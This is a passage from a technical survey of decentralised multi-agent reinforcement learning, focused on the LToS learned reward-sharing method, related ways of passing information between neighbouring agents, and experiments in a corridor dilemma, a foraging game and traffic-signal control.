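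After training, agents no longer need to exchange rewards, but both policies still need the neighbours' observations, and the low-level policy still needs the incoming weights. An agent generally can't work out a neighbour's weights, even with a copy of the neighbour's policy, because the neighbour also uses observations from its own neighbours.

### Devices that make training work

Without adjustment, a softmax layer would initially split the reward roughly equally, so an agent with four neighbours would keep only about 20%. Yi and colleagues set the layer's starting parameters so that agents initially keep 50% in the two games, 80% on the traffic grid and 90% in Shenzhen. Giving the agent a high initial share also slows later changes, because the gradient for each softmax score is proportional to the current share. A neighbour's share that starts at 5% therefore changes more slowly than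 one that starts at 20%.

In the traffic tests, the agents also hold their shares for 15 steps at a time. With the discount factor of 0.8 used there, a reward 15 steps away counts only 3.5% as much as one received now, so the shares stay constant over most of the period that matters to the low-level policy. Algorithm 1 is written for shares that change at every step, so to value a longer-lasting choice correctly, line 15 would have to reuse the same weights until the 15 steps are over.

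Yi and colleagues recommend infrequent updates and a small learning rate for the high-level policy. They argue that a small change in the shares only slightly changes the shaped rewards, so the low-level policies remain useful. Slow change also keeps stored records relevant. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that obsolete experience in a replay buffer keeps confusing an agent while the other agents learn, and reports that earlier researchers had used short buffers or none. An LToS agent's Q-network takes the shares as an input, which protects it against changes in the shares but not against changes in how neighbours act. Yi and colleagues did not always follow their own advice, using a high-level learning rate of 0.001 in traffic but 0.1 in the corridor game, with an update at every step.

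Neighbours must also replay the same moments. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) introduced synchronised replay for agents with a joint reward. In its example, two agents succeed only if they choose the same one of two actions. If they learn from different moments, they may settle on different actions. LToS has a more basic need for synchronisation because its updates combine an agent's observation with the weights its neighbours choose for the same moment.

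Agents can synchronise replay by starting their random number generators from the same seed. Omidshafiei and colleagues point out that agreeing once, before training, is enough, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the buffers must be the same size. Synchronised replay is harder when agents move. In the foraging game, an agent's neighbours are the three nearest agents, and an old record may involve agents that have since moved away. The agent would still have to exchange weights and gradients with them, so communication between current neighbours wouldn't be enough.

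Changing neighbours also create a problem for the high-level network. Its outputs normally have a fixed order, but each share has to go to the right neighbour even if the neighbours are listed in a different order at the next step. Yi and colleagues process the inputs with DGN's order-independent method and modify the network so that its outputs are in the same order as the neighbours.

Synchronised replay is the only one of these devices that strictly requires prior agreement. The agents have to agree on a seed, a buffer size, a batch size and an update schedule. They also need a common discount factor and a common unit of reward, or their values wouldn't add up to the global objective. An agent could choose its own starting share, learning rate and network structure. It could also choose how often to change its shares, provided its neighbours keep using the last weight they received.

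### Lost, late and false messages

Yi and colleagues describe no tests with unreliable communication. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* gives delays, errors and the need to keep some rewards confidential as reasons to avoid sharing rewards. The likely effects of unreliable communication on LToS follow from its algorithm.

Losing a message that carries a weight can make sharing change the total reward. Suppose an agent moves 10% of its reward from neighbour A to neighbour B, but the message to A is lost. If A keeps using its old share, the agent's weights add up to 110%.

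If a message is lost, leaving its record out of the update is better than replacing the missing number with zero. In traffic, where rewards are negative, a zero in place of a lost reward would look like an empty queue. A zero in place of a lost gradient would do more lasting damage. If a junction has 20 cars queuing, every gradient it receives contains −20, so a zero would look like a large advantage, and the junction would shift its shares towards the neighbour whose link had failed.

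If only one agent leaves a record out of its buffer, all its later records move up one place, and the same random number then selects different moments for different agents. Storing records by episode and time step, as Omidshafiei and colleagues do, keeps them aligned, but neighbours still have to agree to skip any moment that one of them is missing.

Delays matter less for training than for acting, because updates can be postponed. An agent can't wait indefinitely for observations and weights before acting, although ten-second traffic steps leave plenty of time. If it uses older values, it should store the ones it used.

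False messages are harder to handle. A junction that reports twice its real queue doubles its influence on its neighbours' shaped rewards. False gradients can also distort the shares, and the giver can't check them without the neighbour's Q-network and inputs. If a faulty or hacked junction kept reporting very high gradients, its neighbours would give it larger shares of their rewards. They would then pass on most of the penalty for their own queues and have little reason to clear them.

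## How far information must travel through the network

LToS agents exchange messages only with direct neighbours, but the global objective includes every agent's reward. Whether these messages are enough depends on how far an action's effects spread and whether neighbours pass on what they receive.

### When direct neighbours are enough

In some networks, an agent needs only its direct neighbours' rewards. For example, each radio link in the first section sets its own power level and interferes only with its neighbours. If each link chooses its actions based only on its own power level, changing one link's policy never affects rewards two edges away, no matter how long the links run. Dai and colleagues prove that each agent's Q-value then depends only on the states and actions in its own neighbourhood, with no approximation. A link can therefore work towards the global objective by maximising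 the plain sum of its neighbourhood's rewards.

Traffic is different because cars drive on, so ignoring distant junctions introduces an error.

### How influence fades with distance

In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) proved that this error shrinks exponentially with distance. In their basic model, an agent's reward and policy depend only on its own state and action. Its next state depends on its own action and current state and on its neighbours' current states, so influence crosses at most one edge per time step.

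Suppose two situations are identical within $k$ hops of agent $i$ and differ only further away. Agent $i$'s expected rewards are then the same up to step $k$ and can differ only from step $k+1$ onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, its Q-values in the two situations differ by at most

$$\bar r\,\gamma^{k+1} + \bar r\,\gamma^{k+2} + \dots = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}$$

The exponential decay property is the general form of this bound, $c\rho^{k+1}$, for some constant $c$ and some rate $\rho$ below 1. Discounting alone guarantees a rate of $\rho = \gamma$, and the rate can be lower if neighbours influence one another weakly. With $\bar r = 1$ and $c = \bar r/(1-\rho)$, the bound falls as follows:

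| $k$ | Agents within $k$ hops on a large grid | Bound at $\rho = 0.9$ | Bound at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.29 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.31 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 221 | 3.14 | 0.001 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, no Q-value can exceed 10, so a bound of 8.1 for direct neighbours is almost uninformative. The bound falls below 0.1 only at 43 hops, which on a grid covers 3,785 agents. But this is a worst case, in which distant influence arrives at full strength and as early as possible. If cars need three steps to drive one block, for example, the bound is multiplied by $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, with each hop instead of by 0.9.

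LToS lets information travel faster, up to two edges in one step. This is because an agent's action depends on its incoming weights, and the neighbours that set those weights also observe their own neighbours. The bound is therefore weaker, with the factor $\gamma^{k+1}$ becoming $\gamma^{k/2}$ for even $k$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten hops, the bound rises from 3.1 to 5.9.

Discounting can't supply the decay when researchers maximise the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* uses a condition from later work by Qu and co-authors. Each neighbour's state can shift the probabilities of an agent's next state by some maximum amount, and so can the agent's own state and action. The decay property holds if these maximums add up to at most $\rho$ for every agent. For example, if each agent has four neighbours that can each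 shift the probabilities by at most 0.05, and its own state and action can shift them by at most 0.3, $\rho$ is 0.5.

Traffic probably doesn't meet this condition. A junction with 20 waiting cars can't have an empty road ten seconds later, so its current state alone can shift the probabilities of its next state by the maximum of 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so influence may still fade with distance in such a network, but this proof doesn't show that it does.

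### Learning from a limited neighbourhood

The decay property justifies $k$-hop truncation, in which each agent estimates the Q-value of its own reward from states and actions within $k$ hops. Each agent then adjusts its policy to raise the sum of the estimates from all agents in that range. Agents send states, actions and value estimates but can keep their rewards private. Qu and colleagues prove that their version approaches a stationary point of the global objective, with an error proportional to $\rho^{k+1}$. A stationary point is a joint policy at which the gradient is zero, so it may not be the best policy.

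A larger $k$ makes the estimates harder to learn. If every agent has two states and two actions, a table for an agent on a grid needs 1,024 entries at $k = 1$ and 67 million at $k = 2$. *Finite-Sample Convergence* replaces the table with a weighted sum of a few features. This adds a second source of error, because the same number of features must describe more agents as $k$ grows.

Its experiments show this trade-off in a simulated network of machines, where each machine's health depends on its neighbours. With 16 features, machines in a line scored 0.676 per step at $k = 1$ but only 0.392 at $k = 3$. With 32 features, $k = 3$ only matched $k = 1$. On grids, $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ needed 64 features to match $k = 1$. Direct neighbours were therefore enough in this task, though the bound could not have guaranteed this.

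### Averaging value-function parameters

Agents can also learn about the whole network by talking only to direct neighbours, provided they do so repeatedly. In consensus methods, each agent repeatedly replaces its numbers with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. Take the line of three agents from the second section, with starting numbers 6, 0 and 3. Each gives a weight of 1/3 to each neighbour and the remaining weight to itself:

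| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 3 | 2.56 |

All three approach the average, 3, although agents 1 and 3 never exchange a message. Under reward sharing, by contrast, agent 1 never receives any of agent 3's reward.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues applied this idea in 2018 to the parameters of value functions. Every agent keeps its own estimate of the Q-function for the network's average reward. At each step, it adjusts the estimate's parameters using its private reward, sends them to its neighbours and averages the parameters it receives. Because private rewards differ, the adjustments move the agents' estimates apart, and the averaging combines them into one estimate for the whole network. Each agent then uses its estimate to improve its policy.

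Agents never send their rewards, which gives the rewards some privacy but no formal guarantee of it. On the line, agent 2 receives every number that enters agent 1's average. If it also knows agent 1's learning rule, it can calculate what agent 1's parameters were before the latest reward and work out the reward from the change. The method also requires every agent to see the global state and all actions, so agents need information from the whole network even though their messages travel only a short distance.

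Zhang, Yang and colleagues proved convergence for value functions that are weighted sums of features. In *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence*, Dai, Mo and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to neural networks and proved convergence to the global optimum. Their proof must depend on conditions that exclude the two-agent game of the second section, in which agents can get stuck on the worse of two equilibria. On a robot path-planning task, their agents came close to a centralised algorithm's performance.

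### Broadcasting rewards over several rounds

In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025), agents estimate the average reward directly. Mean-field control deals with large populations of interchangeable agents, each of which responds to the distribution of the others rather than to particular individuals. After each step, every agent broadcasts its reward with an identity tag. For a set number of rounds, it adds the rewards it hears to its collection and rebroadcasts the collection, and then it takes the average. The tags stop it from counting a reward twice.

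If the three agents on the line earn 6, 0 and 3, their estimates after one round are 3, 3 and 1.5. Agent 1's estimate is correct by coincidence, because it has only the rewards 6 and 0. After two rounds, all three agents have every reward and the exact average. In general, every agent has every reward after as many rounds as there are edges between the two most distant agents, which is ten on a six-by-six grid.

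The agents also exchange policies. Each tests its latest policy for 20 steps, broadcasts the policy's parameters with its score, and chooses one of the policies it receives, usually a high-scoring one. Benjamin and Abate prove that this can be expected to raise the population's reward faster than a central learner that gives everyone one agent's latest policy, regardless of its quality. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the population settles on one policy, and it doesn't establish convergence.

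In tests with 500 agents, a single round of communication beat independent learning in all six games. The policy exchange seems to account for most of this gain, since giving every agent the true average reward brought no further improvement. Using ten rounds instead of one helped agents with short broadcast ranges in the two games that reward gathering, but slightly reduced their returns in a game that rewards spreading out. Performance changed only slightly when 90% of links failed.

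Copying policies would be risky in a social dilemma, however, because each policy is scored by the agent's own return. A defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma outscores the cooperator it exploits, so its policy would spread. The theorems don't cover this case, because the Prisoner's Dilemma fits neither of the two classes of game that Benjamin and Abate define. Copying also requires interchangeable agents. For example, a junction of three roads can't use a policy made for a junction of four.

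### Coupling policies over several hops

In December 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed letting agents' policies depend on one another directly. In their test, an agent's preference for an action was 90% its own and 10% the average preference of the other agents within a chosen radius $\kappa$. Changing one agent's parameters therefore changes the behaviour of every agent within that radius, which affects rewards one hop further out.

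Each update has four steps:

1. Agents exchange policy parameters with direct neighbours and use a consensus procedure to estimate those of more distant agents.
2. They act for a random number of steps and then collect one snapshot of states and actions from within $\kappa$ hops.
3. They act for a second random period and collect rewards from within $\kappa + 1$ hops.
4. Each agent combines the snapshot and the rewards into an estimate of the gradient and updates its own parameters.

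The random length of the second period removes the need to store Q-values. The period reaches step $\tau$ with probability $\gamma^{\tau/2}$, and agents multiply the reward at that step by another $\gamma^{\tau/2}$. On average, the reward therefore gets its correct weight of $\gamma^{\tau}$.

States, actions and rewards travel only a few hops, but agents reveal all of them, along with their policies. The consensus messages also contain estimates for every agent in the network. In the test, ten robots had 39 parameters each, so each message contained 390 numbers for these estimates alone, and this number grows as agents are added.

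Assuming that each agent's state changes only through its own action, Dai and colleagues prove that the gradient of the global objective tends to zero. In their experiment, robots had to reach a destination quickly without taking the same path as their neighbours. Performance levelled off after about 5,600 updates with a radius of 0, 12,000 with a radius of 1 and 20,000 with a radius of 2. Increasing the radius from 0 to 1 improved the final result substantially, but increasing it from 1 to 2 added little.

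### Suggesting actions

*Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (first posted in December 2024) describes a method for agents that do not reveal their rewards or values. Each agent learns its own policy and, for each neighbour, another that suggests how that neighbour should act. It sends each neighbour its own action probabilities and its suggestions. Training aims to raise the agent's own return, but penalises it if its policy departs from the suggestions it receives or if its suggestions depart from what its neighbours do.

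A simplified calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how suggestions can convey what an agent has at stake. Suppose B cooperates with probability $p$, A suggests that B cooperate with probability $q$, and each incurs a penalty of $\lambda(q-p)^2$. B loses 1 by cooperating, so it prefers $p$ to be $1/(2\lambda)$ below $q$. A gains 3 if B cooperates, so it prefers $q$ to be $3/(2\lambda)$ above $p$. Because A prefers the larger gap, both probabilities rise until $q$ reaches 1. B then cooperates with probability $1 - 1/(2\lambda)$, which is 90% at $\lambda = 5$. If A gained less from B's cooperation than B lost, $p$ would fall to zero.

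The paper's test of two predators hunting one prey uses these payoffs with 4 subtracted from each. Both agents learned to approach the prey almost all the time. Removing the penalties caused a large drop in performance. Across four environments, the method did better than the 2018 consensus method in almost every case.

Privacy is again limited, because a neighbour receives an agent's action probabilities for every situation that came up in training, which is enough to imitate much of the agent's policy. The researchers acknowledge that they offer no formal privacy guarantee and that they assume agents' suggestions are truthful. Their implementation also needs $N^2$ policy networks, or 64 for eight agents.

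The theory consists of a lower bound on the group's return after an update. The bound subtracts penalties for large policy changes and for gaps between suggestions and behaviour, plus a term that depends only on the old policies. That last term puts the bound below the current return even if no policy changes, so the bound can't guarantee that an update will increase the return.

### What decentralised learning can't guarantee

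Most of these guarantees concern stationary points, and *Finite-Sample Convergence* explains why a stronger result is hard to get. It proves that, with either of two features of decentralised learning, a policy can have a zero gradient and still be poor. One is that agents update separately, which in the two-agent game can leave them stuck at a reward of 1 when 2 is possible. More messages wouldn't help in that game, since both agents already see everything.

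The other is partial observability. In the paper's example, agent 1 chooses left or right without seeing agent 2's state, which is L, R or M. Agent 2 earns 1 per step in L or R and nothing in M. When agent 2 is in L or R, it stays there if agent 1's choice matches its state and moves to M otherwise. From M, left takes it to L and right takes it to R. If agent 1 chooses left half the time, the average reward is 2/3 and the gradient is zero, because the benefit of going left in L cancels the harm of going left in R. But choosing left a quarter of the time would raise the average to 10/13, or about 0.77.

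This example is less worrying in practice than the trap, because an even split gives the lowest average of any mixture of left and right, so the slightest noise in learning would push agent 1 away from it. But it shows that an agent's gradient can be zero when the agent could still do better, even if the others don't change what they do.

For ordinary training, the paper therefore proves only that the gradient becomes small. With gradually decreasing learning rates, the bound on the squared gradient falls more slowly than $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps, so halving it takes more than 16 times as many steps. The bound also has a floor, set by the quality of the features and by a truncation error proportional to $\rho^{2(k+1)}$.

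Entropy regularisation can remove the points where learning gets stuck. It adds a bonus for randomness in each agent's policy, multiplied by a strength $\iota$. If $\iota$ is large enough, the regularised objective has a single peak, and the agents approach it from any starting point that the theorem allows. The error falls at a rate of about $T^{-1/2}$, again down to a minimum set by the features and truncation.

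The policy at that peak isn't the best one for the original reward. In the two-agent game, any $\iota$ above 0.75 leaves only one peak. At $\iota = 1$, each agent chooses the better action $a$ about 80% of the time, and they earn 1.33 on average, more than the 1 they would earn in the trap but well below the 2 they would earn under the best policy. Slowly removing the bonus would lead them to 2 in this game, although the theorem doesn't cover a changing bonus. In larger problems, the bonus has to outweigh the curvature of the reward objective in every state, which may leave policies too random to be useful.

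### Estimates and incentives

Better information doesn't by itself make a selfish agent cooperate. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who cared only about its own reward would still defect even if it knew the exact average reward. Truncation, consensus, reward broadcasts and coupled policies all assume that agents are built to pursue the global objective, and use messages to supply the estimates those agents lack. LToS and suggestion sharing instead change what each agent gains from its actions, though an agent's owner could still switch off the penalties for ignoring suggestions.

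| Method | Messages | Range | Privacy | Guarantee | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LToS | Observations, weights, rewards, gradients | Direct neighbours | Policies stay private | Total reward unchanged; no proof of convergence | Changes incentives |
| k-hop truncation | States, actions, value estimates | $k$ hops | Rewards stay private | Near a stationary point | Estimates |
| Parameter consensus | Value-function parameters | Direct neighbours, repeatedly; global state visible to all | Rewards never sent, but neighbours may infer them | Convergence with linear value functions | Estimates |
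| Reward broadcasts | Tagged rewards, policies and scores | One hop further per round | Rewards and policies revealed | Faster expected improvement under strong assumptions | Estimates |
| Coupled policies | States, actions, rewards, policy parameters | $\kappa$ hops for states and actions, $\kappa+1$ for rewards, whole network for parameters | Almost nothing private | Gradient tends to zero | Estimates |
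| Suggestion sharing | Action probabilities and suggestions | Chosen neighbours | Rewards and values never sent | Lower bound that doesn't ensure improvement | Changes incentives |

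## Tests of learned sharing in a dilemma, a foraging game and traffic control

There is no proof that LToS converges, so the case for it rests on experiments. Yi and colleagues tested it in 2022 on a corridor game, a foraging game and two simulated road networks, with five training runs per method. They also ran three simpler learners, which help to separate the effects of its parts:

| Learner | Uses neighbours' observations | Shares reward | Learns its shares |
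|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | No | – |
| DGN | Yes | No | – |
| Fixed LToS | Yes | Yes | No |
| LToS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DQN is standard Q-learning with a neural network, and DGN is the graph-based learner that LToS uses for its low-level policy. Comparing DQN with DGN measures the effect of the graph network, comparing DGN with fixed LToS measures that of sharing at a constant rate, and comparing fixed LToS with LToS measures that of learning the shares.

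In fixed LToS, every agent keeps the same fraction of its reward throughout and splits the rest equally among its neighbours. Yi and colleagues set this fraction to 50% in the corridor game. In the other tests, they chose it by grid search, trying a list of values and keeping the best. LToS starts from the same shares as fixed LToS, so the two differ only in whether the shares change. But this also gives LToS a tuned starting point, and the tests don't measure how well it performs from a poor one.

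### The corridor game

Two agents start on opposite sides of the middle of a corridor, which has one goal in the middle and one at each end. Reaching a goal earns 1, and every step costs 0.01. The middle goal is closer, but only one agent can have it, and if both arrive together, chance decides which. The game ends as soon as either agent reaches a goal. Without the step costs, the expected payoffs are:

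| | B goes to its end | B goes to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to its end** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **A goes to the middle** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Going to the middle is defection. It gains an agent 0.5 if the other agent also defects, but if the other cooperates, it only saves the agent the penalty for a few steps.

DQN and DGN both settled on mutual defection, with an average reward of about 0.5 out of a possible 1. The graph network made no difference because both agents already see the whole corridor. Fixed LToS learned to cooperate, but slowly, probably because of the payoffs. With a 50% share, each agent learns from the average reward. If its partner always goes to the middle, this average is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to cooperate until its partner sometimes does.

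LToS learned to cooperate quickly. It did about as well as a single learner that controlled both agents, and as Coco-Q, an older method based on side payments that is hard to extend beyond two players. Fixed shares also led to cooperation, but learning the shares made it faster.

In the solution LToS found, one agent at first gives all its reward to the other. Yi and colleagues say this keeps both from defecting. The giver gains nothing by taking the middle goal itself. The recipient has a reason not to defect only if the giver is still sharing its reward on reaching its end of the corridor, because the recipient can then collect from two goals instead of one.

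### The foraging game

In the foraging game, Jungle, 20 agents move around a 30 by 30 grid with 12 fixed food sources. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, which loses 4. An agent that attacks an empty cell loses 0.01. Each agent observes an 11 by 11 area of the grid, and its neighbours are the three nearest agents.

In fixed LToS, each agent keeps half of its reward and gives a sixth to each neighbour. This lowers an agent's shaped reward for attacking a neighbour when it could eat instead, but still rewards attacking when no food is in reach. An agent that attacks instead of eating keeps half of the extra 1 it earns and bears a sixth of the victim's loss of 4, so its shaped reward falls by 0.17. An agent with no food in reach gives up nothing by attacking, so it keeps half of the full 2, bears the same share of the victim's loss, and gains 0.33.

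Equal shares of this size therefore deter agents that are eating but not those still looking for food. A potential victim could deter a hungry neighbour by giving it more than a quarter of its own reward instead of a sixth. Learned shares allow this kind of adjustment.

The average rewards per agent per step were 0.24 for DQN, 0.66 for DGN, 0.71 for fixed LToS and 0.86 for LToS. Yi and colleagues estimate a loose upper bound of 0.95 from the initial distance between agents and food. Together, the 20 LToS agents collected about 17 per step from 12 food sources. Every attack lowers the total, so agents must often have eaten side by side at the same source. DGN agents tended to hesitate when others were near the same food.

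LToS scored 0.62 more than DQN. Of this gain, 0.42 came from the graph network, 0.05 from sharing rewards at a fixed rate, and 0.15 from learning how much to share.

Yi and colleagues write that "a fixed reward sharing scheme does not bring any gain over DGN" in this game, although their figures are 0.71 for the fixed scheme and 0.66 for DGN. They may have regarded the difference as noise, but their table gives only averages. Five runs per method are enough to establish a large difference. For example, if LToS and fixed LToS were equally good, the chance of all five LToS runs beating all five fixed runs would be only 1 in 252. But five runs are a weak basis for judging a gap of 0.05.

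Yi and colleagues also varied the number of agents, with food in proportion:

| Agents | Food sources | DGN | Fixed LToS | LToS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 18 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 24 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

LToS did best at every group size, but its lead over DGN shrank from 0.19 with ten agents to 0.05 with fifty. The map stayed the same size, so larger groups had food closer by, and even agents that shared nothing did well. The test therefore varies crowding as well as the number of agents learning together.

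Fixed sharing helped groups of up to 30 agents and harmed larger ones. The other settings stayed the same, so the 50% share was probably not adjusted for each group size. An agent that keeps 100% of its reward is in effect a DGN agent, so the best fixed share should do at least as well as DGN. LToS's lead over well-chosen fixed shares should therefore be at most 0.06 with 40 agents and 0.05 with 50, about half its lead over fixed sharing in the table.

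In runs with different numbers of neighbours, LToS scored 0.83 with one, 0.84 with two, 0.86 with three, 0.66 with four and 0.80 with five. One neighbour was enough for most of the gain. The drop at four may reflect unstable training, because the score should not have recovered at five if sharing simply became harder to learn with each added neighbour. The number of neighbours also determines whose observations an agent receives, so these runs don't isolate the effect of sharing rewards with more agents.

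### Two road networks

The first road network is a six-by-six grid of 36 junctions. The rate at which cars enter it changes every ten minutes, from as low as one every five seconds to as high as two per second. The second is a part of Shenzhen with 33 junctions and an hour of real traffic flows. The score is the average number of red lights that a vehicle waits for at each junction, so lower is better:

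| Network | DQN | DGN | Fixed LToS | LToS | Loose lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-by-six grid | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Shenzhen | 13.99 | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

Compared with DGN, LToS reduced the number of red lights by 26% on the grid and 15% in Shenzhen. Fixed sharing made little difference in either network. On the grid it was slightly worse than not sharing. This is odd because the share was chosen by grid search, and a search that included agents keeping 100% of their reward should have matched DGN. Either the search left that value out or differences of this size are noise.

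The graph network accounts for almost all of the improvement over DQN in Shenzhen, but for little more than a third of it on the grid. Comparing LToS only with DQN would therefore have greatly exaggerated the benefit of sharing in Shenzhen.

Yi and colleagues also plotted how much reward each junction on the grid kept during an episode. Most junctions kept less during the two busiest ten-minute periods, the first and fourth, and least in the fourth, when two cars arrived per second instead of one. Junctions at the edge behaved very differently from those inside. The inner junctions kept similar shares in quiet periods, but at peak times their shares diverged and formed cross-like patterns on the map.

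Yi and colleagues conclude that heavy traffic requires closer cooperation, which the junctions achieve by becoming less selfish. This is plausible, since a junction does more harm by releasing cars into a full road than into an empty one. But the plots show only that the shares change with the traffic. To test whether the change helps, one could hold a trained network's shares at their quiet-period levels during the peak and see whether queues grow.

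Reward-sharing weights that change could also help by giving agents information, since a junction's incoming weights partly reflect traffic two blocks away. Fixed weights don't provide this information, so better incentives may not explain the whole gap between LToS and fixed LToS. Giving agents the reward-sharing weights produced by a trained LToS network, but training them only on their own rewards, would help test this.

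### Rival methods

Yi and colleagues compared LToS with five other methods: the 2018 consensus method (here called ConseNet), NeurComm, Intention Propagation, LIO and QMIX. Agents pass messages to one another in NeurComm and Intention Propagation, and in LIO they give one another extra rewards. QMIX trains centrally and combines the agents' Q-values into one for the whole team.

| Method | Jungle (higher is better) | Grid (lower is better) | Shenzhen (lower is better) |
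|---|---|---|---|
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| DGN | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| NeurComm | −0.05 | 0.71 | 2.27 |
| ConseNet | −0.04 | 0.78 | 7.63 |
| Intention Propagation | 0.63 | 4.67 | 5.52 |
| LIO | 0.00 | 7.74 | 19.15 |
| QMIX | 0.04 | 5.94 | 19.74 |

In the corridor game, ConseNet, NeurComm and QMIX learned to cooperate, though slowly. LIO agents cooperated early but not steadily, and Intention Propagation stayed just above 0.5.

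Many of the scores in the table are too poor to show much about the ideas behind the methods, and some look like failures to train at all. In Jungle, NeurComm and ConseNet score below 0, the score of an agent that stood still and was never attacked. On the grid, LIO's score is more than eight times as bad as that of DQN, whose agents make no attempt to cooperate.

Yi and colleagues suggest reasons for several of the failures. In Jungle, constantly changing neighbours disrupt NeurComm's messages. ConseNet assumes that agents observe everything, and LIO agents can't tell one another apart. QMIX agents learned that attacks are harmful but mostly avoided eating as well. On the grid, QMIX kept the lights green in one direction and red in the other, which permanently blocked two rows of junctions at the border. LIO may be too sensitive to its settings, because one bad decision can cause a jam that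 suddenly changes everyone's rewards.

Yi and colleagues tuned the baselines by grid search as well, but most of these problems concern whether a method suits a task. For instance, results from Jungle can't show whether paying other agents works better than sharing reward with them if the paying agents don't know whom they are paying.

NeurComm is the strongest of the five in traffic. LToS beat it by 18% on the grid and 25% in Shenzhen, but NeurComm ran with a spatial discount that may have put it at a disadvantage. DGN did better than all five in Jungle and Shenzhen. The comparisons with DGN and fixed LToS are the best evidence for learned sharing, because both are strong learners and differ from LToS in fewer ways.

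All the tests assume that agents report their rewards truthfully and that every message arrives.

### Later evidence

Yi and colleagues published their code, but several literature searches up to late 2026 found no paper that reruns LToS or uses it as a baseline. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* discusses LToS as related work but does not include it among the five methods it compares with its own. The results above therefore appear to come only from the group that developed LToS.

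Researchers have continued to use neighbours' rewards in traffic control, though not with shares that the junctions learn. Some systems still train each junction on its own traffic alone. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2026) does this, while warning that such a reward doesn't guarantee better traffic across the network . Rezaali and colleagues instead mix a local reward with one for the surrounding region:

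$$r_i = \beta\, r_i^{\text{local}} + (1-\beta)\, r_i^{\text{regional}}$$

The weight $\beta$ plays a role like that of the retained share, but all junctions in a region have the same one.

In *CityLight*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested reward sharing between neighbours on a much larger scale, using five road networks with 97 to 13,952 junctions and three random seeds. Each junction learns from its own reward plus a fixed multiple of its neighbours' average reward. Using the average keeps junctions with many neighbours from having larger rewards than others. On each network, CityLight's throughput was about 9% to 14% higher than the best competing method's.

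Very little of this came from the neighbours' rewards. When Zeng and colleagues removed them, throughput fell by 1.28%. Removing any one of three components that process information about neighbouring junctions reduced it by more, between 1.66% and 2.23%. As in Yi and colleagues' tests, better use of neighbours' observations improved performance more than a fixed rule for counting their rewards.

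CoordLight's reward includes the queues on a junction's outgoing lanes, and Zhang and colleagues report shorter average travel times than with competing methods. Their ablation studies, which remove parts of a system to measure each part's effect, test how CoordLight represents traffic and how it learns from neighbours' states and actions, but don't isolate the contribution of the reward.

A July 2026 experiment does isolate it. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, trained 196 simulated junctions on a Manhattan grid and varied only whose rewards each junction learned from. They added the rewards at full weight instead of dividing them up. The averages over three seeds were:

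| Rewards each junction learns from | Average queue | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 6.77 | 298 |
| Its own and direct neighbours' | 6.68 | 276 |
| All within two hops | 6.50 | 259 |
| All 196 junctions' | 15.62 | 969 |

Including direct neighbours shortened the average wait by 7%, but waits varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of around 50 seconds) that this could be chance. In a second set of runs, the same change shortened the wait by 5%, from 301 to 286 seconds. The shorter queue with two-hop rewards is less likely to be due to chance, because those queues varied by only about 0.06 between seeds.

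Vehicles waited more than three times as long under the team reward as when each junction learned only from its own reward. Zhao and Li attribute this to noise from the other 195 junctions' rewards.

Fixed ways of including neighbours' rewards have brought small gains at best in traffic control, whether junctions divide their rewards, as in fixed LToS, or add them, as in the newer systems. Yi and colleagues report much larger gains, but only when the shares could change, and none of the later experiments tested changeable shares.

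Zhao and Li say the gain in their traffic test was small because a junction's own queue already reflects most of the effects of its actions. Their local reward also penalises a difference between inflow and outflow. This penalty may cover part of a junction's effect on the next one, leaving less for neighbours' rewards to add.

The result was very different in an artificial game with twenty agents on a ring, where the most tempting action harms the next two agents but not the one that takes it. Agents that learned from their own rewards alone reached a total reward of −159. When they also counted the rewards of agents one step away, the total rose to +158, with almost no variation across five seeds.

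## Other schemes in which learning agents transfer reward

During training, LToS adjusts how much of each agent's reward goes to which agents. CoPO and D3C do something similar and also aim for a high total reward for the group. Most of the other schemes start with agents that maximise only their own reward, so they have to give those agents an incentive to transfer any of it.

### CoPO: one mixture for a whole population

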